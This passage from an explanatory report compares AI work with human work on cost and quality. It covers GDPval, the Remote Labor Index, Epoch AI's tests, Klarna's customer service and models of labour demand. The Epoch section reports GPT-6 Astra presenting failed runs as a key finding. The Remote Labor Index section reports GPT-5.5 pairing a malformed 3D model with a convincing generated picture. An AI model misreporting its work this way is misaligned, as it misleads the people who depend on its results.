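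The points are invented, and the basic model treats all tasks as equally difficult, so real offices may change more gradually, though Huang and colleagues find that the main patterns survive when difficulty varies. The model gives employers a reason to distrust their estimates of review cost. A firm may budget for 12 minutes of checking per task and get none, because skipping the check makes sense from the staff's point of view. Better AI can make this worse by leading more people to stop checking.

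Good checking also takes expertise. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI agent start-up, argues in *No, AI won't take all the jobs. Here's why* that the people best able to check an AI's work are often those whose jobs it threatens. He notes that someone who speaks no French can't tell whether a French translation is clumsy or obscene. Lawyers have faced consequences for filing invented citations without checking them.

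The need for experts to check AI's work is a good argument against dismissing all of them, but a weaker one against dismissing most of them. If checking takes 12 minutes for each one-hour task, one expert can check what five used to produce. Jeffries quotes the programmer Victor Taelin, whose AI built a working prototype in about three days while he spent 95% of the time playing games. Taelin had to step in every 30 minutes, so the AI couldn't have finished without him. Whether anyone loses work in a case like this depends on whether one programmer can supervise several projects at once.

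Jeffries' objection gets stronger with time. Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors become experts by doing routine work, so a profession that automates it trains fewer people who can later check the AI's output. If experts then become scarce and expensive, review costs rise, and some tasks could cross back over the threshold.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, became the standard example of a firm that misjudged what was good enough. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the equivalent of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that there were 25% fewer repeat inquiries (announcement reproduced in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles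 two-thirds of customer service chats*). It expected the assistant to improve its results by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

Finextra reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported the reversal alongside an IBM survey in which only about one in four AI projects delivered the promised return.

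Klarna's rehiring was limited in scope. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial of remote staff who might eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna already employed through outside contractors. Klarna also promised that customers could always reach a person. A spokesperson told CX Dive that AI would keep solving "the easy stuff". Six months later, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. It also claimed that satisfaction was still on par (CX Dive, 2025).

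An AI can match human agents' satisfaction scores and still give worse service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers to complicated questions, though most of what they ask is simple and repetitive. The average score over millions of chats can be good even when the few difficult ones go badly. The comparison also favors the AI if it gets the easy questions and people get the rest. Klarna's managers seem to have been right about most chats but wrong about the rest, and satisfaction scores, their main measure of quality, were poorly suited to revealing the mistake.

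The savings Klarna announced are harder to see in its accounts. Its spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, but Fintech Takes (2025) pointed out that the larger drop came before the assistant existed. Spending then rose to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, when Klarna put its savings from the assistant at $60 million, from $42 million a year earlier. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported $58 million, up from $51 million.

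The company was growing quickly, so it might have spent far more without AI. Between those last two figures, service costs fell from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6% but rose by about 5% per active customer. The accounts don't separate chats from other operations, so it's hard to draw a firmer conclusion.

Staff numbers don't settle the question either. Klarna's workforce shrank from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 two years later, according to Banking Dive (2025). Its *Form 6-K* (2026) put the total fall by the end of 2025 at 49%. But those figures cover every department and apparently leave out the contractors' agents, who answered many of the customers.

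Klarna could afford to experiment because most of its mistakes cost little. Its average customer brought in about $30 a year, so losing one over a frustrating chat cost the company roughly that much in annual revenue. Customers who also used its banking services brought in $107, and Klarna was trying to win more of them. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that investors wouldn't cheer a $2 million saving on software and would look at growth and what Klarna offered its customers. As each customer becomes more valuable, the same wrong answer costs more, so the standard for an acceptable chat rises.

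## How this differs from waiting for human-level AI

The human-level threshold is the point at which AI's work is as good as a competent professional's, whatever it costs. For a single task, let *a* be the quality of the AI's work, *b* the lowest quality the buyer will pay for, and *m* the quality of a competent professional's work. AI reaches the human-level threshold when *a* ≥ *m*. It reaches the cost threshold when *a* ≥ *b* and its full cost is below the human cost. (An AI that reaches *b* only some of the time can still qualify if failed attempts and checking are cheap enough.)

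Under Premise 3, *b* is often below *m*, and in those cases AI can reach the cost threshold before it reaches human level. If the AI is good but expensive, it reaches human level first.

### Definitions of human-level AI

The best-known definitions of human-level AI cover far more than one task. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". OpenAI's charter (2018) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI by performance and breadth. AI at their "competent" level at least matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

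A fourth definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey discussed below. It requires very high quality but allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person.

| Definition | Range of work | Quality | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of AI researchers | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human cost |
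| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not included |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | A wide range of non-physical tasks | At least the median skilled adult | Not included |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost |
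| Cost threshold | One task | Good enough for the buyer | Below human cost, checking included |

The survey of AI researchers also requires AI to be cheaper than people, but its definition is much stricter than the cost threshold because it covers every task. If machines did everything better and more cheaply than people except settling divorces, they would not meet the definition, even though every translator could already be out of work. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what firms adopt. Morris and colleagues left out deployment because legal and social obstacles can delay it for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do. These are sensible ways to define a technical milestone, but they make it a poor guide to when people will lose work.

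Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, an AI lawyer that cost five times as much as a human one would count as human-level AI, though few clients would switch to it. If the price of a given level of capability keeps falling by 71% a year, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates, a model that costs five times as much as a person would cost the same as a person after about 16 months. The definition's limit of five times covers only the cost of running the model, so checking its work would cost extra.

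### Quality and cost together

The examples below are mostly familiar from earlier sections.

| | AI costs less than a human | AI costs more than a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below human quality | A clumsy product description that still sells the protein powder | A spreadsheet of scanned bills with some invented amounts, which someone has to check against every bill |
| At human quality | A simple customer service question | A vision system that checks ingredients for five bakers |

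Both thresholds lead to the same prediction for the customer service question, which AI can take over, and the scanned bills, which it can't. For the other two tasks, someone waiting for human-level AI would expect the copywriter to keep the product description and the bakers to lose the ingredient checks, while the cost-threshold argument implies the opposite.

The best models can cost too much for a task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that "Many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", Anthropic's top public model. They therefore left industries such as government and real estate out of their test of frontier AI. A cheaper model may still do those tasks well enough, so AI can displace workers even where frontier models are too expensive to use.

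### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested AI on tasks that professionals had based on their own work. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and came from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. They wrote 1,320 tasks, each with a request and usually some reference files. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

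Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. If AI and professionals were equally good, the figure would be at least 50%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its newer GPT-5.2. AI therefore probably passed human level on these tasks within months of the first results.

An appendix to *GDPval* estimates when using AI starts to save money. An expert has the AI try the task, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the AI's version isn't better than a professional's. Doing the task by hand takes 404 minutes and costs $361 on average, at median wages for each occupation. Reviewing the AI's version takes 109 minutes and costs $86. The AI itself costs less than a dollar. Those averages imply the following costs per task:

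| Model | Win rate | One try, then fix it yourself | Retry until it succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $307 | $223 |

The break-even win rate is $87 ÷ $361, or about 24%. GPT-4o's win rate was lower, so using it wasted the expert's time. With o4-mini, the expert saved about 5%, even though the model lost most of its comparisons with professionals. With GPT-5, the saving was 15% on one try. AI therefore crossed the cost threshold on the average task at about half the win rate needed for parity, though the savings at that point were small.

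The retry figures assume that a failed attempt doesn't change a model's chance of succeeding on the next one. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect this is too pessimistic, because a professional would adjust the instructions after seeing what went wrong.

They also assume that the expert rejects any work worse than a professional's, which premise 3 denies. When other experts examined a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the time, this suggests that only about 18% of its work was unusable. If the expert redoes only that 18%, the average cost falls to about $151, a saving of 58% instead of 15%, so most of the potential saving comes from lowering the standard.

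Catastrophic results, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, made up about 3% of the losses, or nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. In the worst case, where the reviewer misses all of them and professionals never make such mistakes, the saving disappears once each catastrophic result costs more than about $11,500. One such mistake could easily cost a hospital or law firm more than that. Patwardhan and colleagues say their estimates exclude this cost.

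Some of the other omissions make AI look worse than it should. The estimates include the cost of reviewing AI's work but not the professional's, and they use the median wage, although experienced professionals cost more. The tasks, however, favour AI because they come with full instructions and involve no conversation with colleagues, no proprietary software and little of the unwritten knowledge people pick up in a job. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

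### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, along with their briefs, input files and prices. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633. Three evaluators judged each AI version, which passed if a majority thought that it met the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it.

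In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

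Better models account for only part of the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a limit of $30 per project for the early agents. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until the work improved or the budget ran out.

Mazeika and colleagues measure savings as "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of the projects if a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. For Manus alone, this can't have been more than about 1.2%, because the few projects it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Autoflation leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, so it suits a buyer who knows in advance which projects AI can do.

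A buyer who doesn't know which projects AI will complete has to pay for every attempt. Suppose each attempt uses Fable 5's full $150 limit, and someone earning $50 an hour checks the result in 11.4 minutes, the evaluators' average in the original study. To save money, AI must succeed about 25% of the time at the average project price of $633, and about 80% of the time at the median price of $200. Fable 5 was below both thresholds. Fable 5.2 would be above the first but not the second, if it costs about the same to run. These are rough estimates, since many attempts cost less than the limit and a sensible buyer would start with the kinds of work AI does well, such as logos and sound effects. Even so, a model could complete two projects in five and still lose the buyer money on projects at the median price.

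The standard for passing is also closer to human level than the phrase "reasonable client" suggests, because the evaluators compare the AI's version with work bought at full price. A client with $30 to spend on an animation might accept one that a client who had paid $600 would send back.

Real clients may also accept work that the evaluators would reject. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model alongside a convincing picture made with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. A firm that relied on such a judge would think AI had crossed the cost threshold on many more projects than it had.

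### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. Each had one attempt and no human help.

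The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch* because they would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

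Newer models did no better by this standard in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. If Epoch would pay a contractor for work of that quality, AI has met the lower of its two standards for acceptable work on that task.

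### Why the results differ

The same model can look nearly as good as a professional on one of these tests and nearly useless on another. GPT-5 had a 39% win rate on GDPval but successfully completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

The kind of work probably matters more than the length of the project. GPT-5 and the other models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Index has many projects in 3D design, architecture, animation and video, where an agent has to operate specialised software and judge the result by eye. AI could produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly.

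Epoch's tasks are closer to GDPval's, but the models had to find more of the context themselves and meet every requirement to pass. An expert grading for GDPval could prefer a flawed AI report if the professional's was worse, but the same flaw would fail the task at Epoch.

GDPval is the most informative of the three about the cost threshold because it includes the time people spend reviewing and redoing work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a buyer could give AI a whole project and get back work as good as a freelancer's. Epoch's results are good evidence that AI has not reached human level as an independent researcher. They are much weaker evidence about cost, because work that scores 65% might take a person ten minutes or two days to fix.

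### Forecasts under different definitions

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on the definition. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median member of each group thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

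The same people were asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, about 20 years before their dates for AGI. The Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform top professionals in every occupation, and programming is unlikely to be the last one it reaches. The AGI dates are also forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

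Even the nearer date may be later than the real one. The experts' median forecast was that AI would manage 3.4-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours.

The wording of a survey question alone can change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that people picture something quite different when they think about jobs, and it is a good reason not to plan a career around either date.

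The AGI and all-tasks questions in the two surveys don't estimate when AI will reach the cost threshold. A translator who reads "2050" as the year when AI will threaten translation is using the date for the last desk job AI will be able to do, at a quality few clients ask for.

### The objection from low scores on whole projects

AI could be displacing many people even though it fails most whole projects, and every task in Epoch's test. A project consists of many tasks, and a single score for the whole project can hide most of what AI does. Suppose a project has ten parts that each take a person an hour, and AI does nine of them acceptably. The AI scores zero because the project as a whole fails. But if a person spends 12 minutes checking each part and an hour redoing the bad one, the project takes three hours of human work instead of ten.

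Whole-project scores also stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. If a project has ten parts and the AI's errors are independent, a whole-project score of 2.5% corresponds to about 69% success on each part, and a score of 41.3% to about 92%. In practice, errors aren't independent and projects don't divide so neatly, but a moderate improvement on the parts can still raise the whole-project score a great deal. A low score this year is therefore weak evidence about next year's score.

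Epoch's result is also weaker as evidence against displacement because the test leaves out a task AI can already do, which makes AI look less useful to an employer than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The objection is stronger for buyers who need a finished product and have nobody to repair it. Someone who hires a freelancer for a single floor plan can't do much with one that is nine-tenths finished, and will probably keep hiring a freelancer, who may use AI to do the job in fewer hours. Dividing a project also takes time, because someone has to decide which parts to give the AI and check that the results fit together. If this work and the repairs take as long as the AI saves, a low whole-project score does mean that people keep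 their hours. That happened to the few freelancers in Wang and colleagues' study who relied on AI for a whole task.

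## What cheap automation does to the demand for workers

Premise 4 is that cheaper output does not raise demand enough to use up the hours AI saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo split automation's effect on the demand for workers into three parts. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for human work that comes from automation lowering costs and prices. The reinstatement effect is the demand for people in new kinds of tasks. Demand for workers falls if the displacement effect is larger than the other two combined.

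So-so automation displaces a worker as completely as brilliant automation does, but it hardly lowers prices, so its productivity effect is tiny. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo consider it the greater threat to jobs. Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* gives two of Acemoglu's examples: self-checkout kiosks that keep getting stuck and automated phone lines that customers dislike.

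### How the size of the saving matters

Suppose labour is a firm's only cost. AI then takes over a share *a* of the tasks and does each one for a fraction *s* less than a person. The cost of a unit of output falls from 1 to 1 − *as*. Each unit needs only 1 − *a* of the labour it used to. If competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, the earlier formula for hours, with *e* again as the price elasticity of demand, becomes

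new hours ÷ old hours = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *as*)^(−*e*)

The table shows the result when AI takes over a fifth of the tasks (*a* = 0.2). The last column gives the elasticity at which workers keep all their hours.

| Saving on each automated task | Hours left if *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 2 | Break-even elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
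| 90% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| 100% (AI is free) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

With a 5% saving, workers lose nearly a fifth of their hours at any realistic elasticity. With a 90% saving and an elasticity of 1, they lose only 2%. At that elasticity, buyers spend the same total in both cases, but the AI provider receives about 19% of it with the 5% saving and 2.4% with the 90% saving.

However cheap AI gets, the break-even elasticity never falls below 1, so even brilliant automation cuts workers' hours in a profession whose customers don't buy much more at lower prices. But it leaves those customers with more money than a small saving would, and they can spend it on things that employ other workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 90% saving on the automated tasks cuts workers' hours by 12% and buyers' spending by 9%. A 5% saving cuts hours by 20% and spending by only half a percent. Brilliant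 automation can therefore make premise 4 true of a profession but not of the whole economy.

### Cheap work and heavily checked work

"So-so" refers to the size of the saving, not the quality of the work. GymBeam's product descriptions may be clumsy, but using AI to write them isn't so-so automation, because it costs almost nothing. If a lawyer takes 57 minutes to check a well-written AI contract that would have taken an hour to draft, the automation is so-so because it saves only three minutes.

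The effect on workers also depends on who checks the AI's work. Suppose an accountant on $75 an hour checks work that a bookkeeper on $25 an hour used to do. If the check takes 19 minutes for each hour of bookkeeping replaced, it costs $23.75 and the firm saves 5%. If a fifth of all bookkeeping is done this way and the elasticity of demand is 1, bookkeepers lose 19% of their hours, and accountants gain about a third as many hours as bookkeepers lose.

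If another bookkeeper does the checking and takes 57 minutes, the firm again saves 5%, but bookkeepers as a group lose only three minutes of work for each hour automated. Heavy checking therefore threatens a profession mainly when people outside it do the checking.

AI saves more when the standard for the work is lower. In the GDPval estimates, using GPT-5 cut an expert's costs by 15% when the work had to be of professional quality and by 58% when anything usable was enough. Nearly all the remaining cost was the expert's time. If prices fell by as much as costs and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, experts would work 92% of their previous hours at the high standard and 65% at the low one. With an elasticity of 2, their hours would rise by 18% at the high standard and more than double at the low one. Premise 3 therefore makes premise 4 matter more, whether hours fall or rise.

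This extra demand appears only if buyers get some of the saving. Shoppers who scan their own groceries do part of the cashier's work unpaid. Acemoglu says in Brown's article that airlines can keep poor phone systems because they face little competition in the US. If a company keeps the entire saving, the price stays the same and hours worked fall by the full share of tasks automated, however well the machine performs.

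Acemoglu also explains why firms adopt technology that saves them so little. Even a small gain is worthwhile to a firm that doesn't bear the cost of displacing its workers. Other firms believe the hype, as he thinks Tesla did when it tried to fully automate its California car plant. Still others accept poor results now because they hope to collect data and be ahead in ten years.

### Evidence on demand

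Cheaper output can create jobs in an industry at first and destroy them later. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. In manufacturing, employment grew alongside productivity for a century or more before productivity gains began to reduce it. Bessen attributes this to demand, which was highly elastic at first and later became satiated. People with one set of clothes buy more when cloth gets cheaper, but have less reason to once their wardrobes are full. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, also by Bessen, notes that this rise and fall in employment is common across manufacturing industries.

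Past job growth in a profession is weak evidence that the next price cut will create more jobs. Whether it does depends on how much unmet demand is left, which is hard to know before prices fall.

Automation can also improve the remaining human work, an effect the formula leaves out. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay co-written by the economist Alex Imas, explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When AI takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

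Suppose a job has five tasks and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If AI takes over one task, the worker can spend 25% more time on each of the other four, which multiplies their combined quality by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Output therefore rises even if the AI does its task only 41% as well as the worker did. Few real tasks improve in proportion to the time spent on them, so the example exaggerates the gain, but it shows how mediocre AI can raise a worker's value. According to the essay, layoffs can still happen if customers don't want the additional output.

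### Automating junior work

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's models, even so-so automation raises total output a little. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) describes a case in which it lowers output in the long run. The model has one sector where people must do junior work, which AI can also do, before they can do senior work, and another where experience doesn't matter.

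In a made-up example, juniors earn $30,000 a year and seniors $60,000, and then AI becomes able to do a junior's work for 5% less. Firms will no longer pay a junior more than $28,500. Seniors become more valuable because junior work is cheaper, and in one version of the model their pay rises to about $61,560. The two salaries add up to slightly more than before, but more of the money comes later in life. If a young person values a dollar of senior pay at 50 cents today, the career is worth about 1.2% less to them than it was before.

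Some young people who would have narrowly preferred this career now choose work that needs no experience, even though they would have produced more over a lifetime in this career. When the current senior workers retire, fewer people are available to replace them, and output falls below its original level.

The damage takes time to appear. Output rises at first because the economy still has all its seniors and now also has cheaper junior work. Those seniors gain most, because they earn the higher senior pay but were never paid the lower junior wage. Any policy that prevented the long-run loss would therefore make someone worse off.

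If AI is much cheaper than juniors, output rises because the productivity gain outweighs the lost experience. So-so automation of *senior* tasks also raises output, because it shifts pay towards the start of a career and attracts more people to the profession.

Asriyan and colleagues tested the theory on industrial robots, which they estimate could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones. With a cost saving of 30%, output in their calibrated model rises 2.6% in the long run, compared with about 3.5% if people had not changed careers or left the workforce. In US data, an industry where the threat from robots was one standard deviation more skewed towards junior tasks lost about 10% more employment, and its workforce got older.

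These results are only indirect evidence about office work, since robots do physical work and Asriyan and colleagues call their calculation back-of-the-envelope. Their theory adds a reason to worry about the supply of future experts even if firms are willing to train juniors, because young people may decide that the early years of a career no longer pay well enough.

### Sudden and gradual adoption

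Cheaper output can raise demand, but too late for the people who lose their work. Esposito and Zhang add this delay to the model behind their adoption rule. In the model, AI uses compute 50% more efficiently, and starting a new product takes less effort. Firms can cut hours on existing products immediately, but they need years to find more customers.

| How the improvement arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours recover after | Hours in year 15 |
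| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once, and firms can expand sales immediately | 0.07% | 4.1 years | 0.27% above the starting level |
| At once, and sales take time to expand | 4.6% | 3 years | 0.32% above |
| Over seven years, and sales take time to expand | 0.23% | 6.8 years | 0.32% above |

The sudden improvement also cuts real wages by 9% at first. In the gradual case, the cuts and the new work largely offset each other as they happen.

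These totals include a large shift in work from older products to newer ones. In the version with immediate expansion, products that existed before the improvement account for a 2.2% fall in hours by year 15, and newer products for a 2.4% rise. The model treats all workers as one household, so it can't show whether the people who lose the old hours get the new ones.

The eventual gain in hours also depends on how people respond to higher incomes. If they prefer more leisure than Esposito and Zhang's main case assumes, hours are still about half a percent below the starting level in year 15. The improvement that Esposito and Zhang simulate is also small. A 50% gain in efficiency cuts the compute needed for a task by a third, while the price of a given level of AI capability falls by 71% a year, according to one estimate given earlier.

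History gives some support to the idea that new firms restore lost work. Between 1978 and 1998, as computers spread, US firms that already existed in 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs, while firms that started hiring in 1978 or later added 43.1 million. Some of that growth would have happened without computers. Esposito and Zhang also cite an estimate that about 60% of US workers in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

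A comparison of job flows in 72 US industries covers the AI period up to the first quarter of 2026. From late 2022 to that quarter, workplaces that were open before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. They lost jobs no faster than between 2019 and 2022, and new workplaces added more jobs than these lost. The loss was 14.7% in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models than average and 12.5% in those one standard deviation less exposed. Each standard deviation of exposure is associated with an extra loss of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

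This is good evidence against a sudden, economy-wide loss of work by early 2026. It is weak evidence about smaller effects because, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge, the data can't distinguish gradual adoption from no effect at all. A dip of 0.23% is far too small to see in these figures. Esposito and Zhang expect a difference to appear within occupations, especially in the hiring of young people, before it appears in industry totals.

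### Jones's case for very good automation

The economist Benjamin Jones (2026) argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that workers are better off if AI far outperforms them at the tasks it takes over. Very productive machines make their output so cheap that people spend little on it. Spending then shifts to the tasks machines still do badly, which Jones calls bottlenecks.

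His main example is farming, which employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% today. Real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and labour still receives about two-thirds of national income. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs $4, mostly because of transport, processing and shop work. Similarly, computers are everywhere, yet business spending on computer equipment and software has peaked at about 4% of GDP.

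Jones shares Acemoglu and Restrepo's worry about machines that are only slightly better than people. He doubts that AI will often be only slightly better, because computers are fast and electricity costs much less than wages. He is probably right about product descriptions, but low electricity costs make little difference to the total cost of work that an expensive expert has to check.

Farming also shows that workers can gain as a group while a particular profession shrinks. Excellent machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so nearly all the farm jobs disappeared. Workers gained by moving to other work. Jones accepts that this can be painful, especially when it happens fast. English farm labourers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took away their winter work, though areas with other jobs saw few riots or none.

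His argument also requires customers to have the money to buy the bottleneck work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how lost wages reduce spending. Suppose a worker loses a $50,000 job, replaces 40% of that income elsewhere, and used to spend half of every dollar on the industry's products. The industry loses $15,000 in sales. If it has 100 equal firms, the one that replaced the worker bears only about $150 of that loss, so it has little reason not to automate. The basic model leaves out productivity gains, so it shows how the productivity effect could weaken but not whether lost spending would outweigh it.

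### Comparative advantage

Jones's argument depends on machines doing some tasks badly. Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. His reason is comparative advantage, which means being better at one task relative to the other things one could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because an hour spent typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

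Compute is the scarce resource for AI, as time is for the venture capitalist. In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. It therefore makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI is five times better at it.

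The forum post *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that comparative advantage leaves people with something to do but is compatible with mass displacement and collapsing wages. In Smith's example, the human doctor provides a fifth as much value as the AI. If compute became so plentiful that the value of its next-best use fell from $2,000 to $50, the AI could hold the appointment for $50, and the human could charge no more than $10.

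Smith replies that the value of compute won't fall like this, because a richer society will always find more uses for it. Econlib argues that compute will stay scarce partly because chips are approaching physical limits, with room for only about a 140-fold gain in density. But it also reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in about two years. Chip density rose far less in that time, so a limit on density doesn't limit how cheap AI can get.

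Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out that if AI could do all valuable work and compute kept growing, wages would settle at or below the value of the compute needed to replace the worker. They would stay above zero and be higher on average than before such AI existed, but they would stop rising with the economy. Labour's share of national income would fall towards zero as compute came to produce nearly everything. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, likewise argues that the market for compute will set pay for office work, and that the ease of copying AI agents won't drive that pay to zero.

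Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic because he gives more weight to resources that nobody can multiply, such as land. In the standard production function he uses, each additional worker adds less when other inputs are fixed. If labour's exponent is 0.6, a tenfold increase in human and artificial workers cuts wages by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold and land has an exponent of 0.1, wages still fall by 21%. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years first. He estimates a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100. Smith shares part of this concern. He notes that horses also had a comparative advantage, but cars made better use of the land and labour that horses needed. He favours limits on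 the land and energy that data centres can take.

When compute is scarce, workers are more likely to keep tasks that would take a lot of it to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests that people could keep doing physical work for a long time because perception and movement take so much computing. Most office work is less protected. At prices from early 2026, the compute for a translated page costs well under a cent, so if a translator charges $50 for the page, compute would have to become more than 5,000 times as expensive before the translator was cheaper. The protection is stronger for the difficult projects on which GPT-6 Astra cost $397 an attempt, at least until that price falls.

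## From tasks to professions: what decides the order

According to premise 5, the order in which AI reaches professions depends on how many of their tasks cross the cost threshold and how freely buyers of their services may choose AI. Counting tasks isn't enough to predict that order, because the tasks in a job affect one another. AI can take over most of a job's tasks without eliminating the job, and it can take over a task that a person would have done more cheaply.

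### Jobs with one task left

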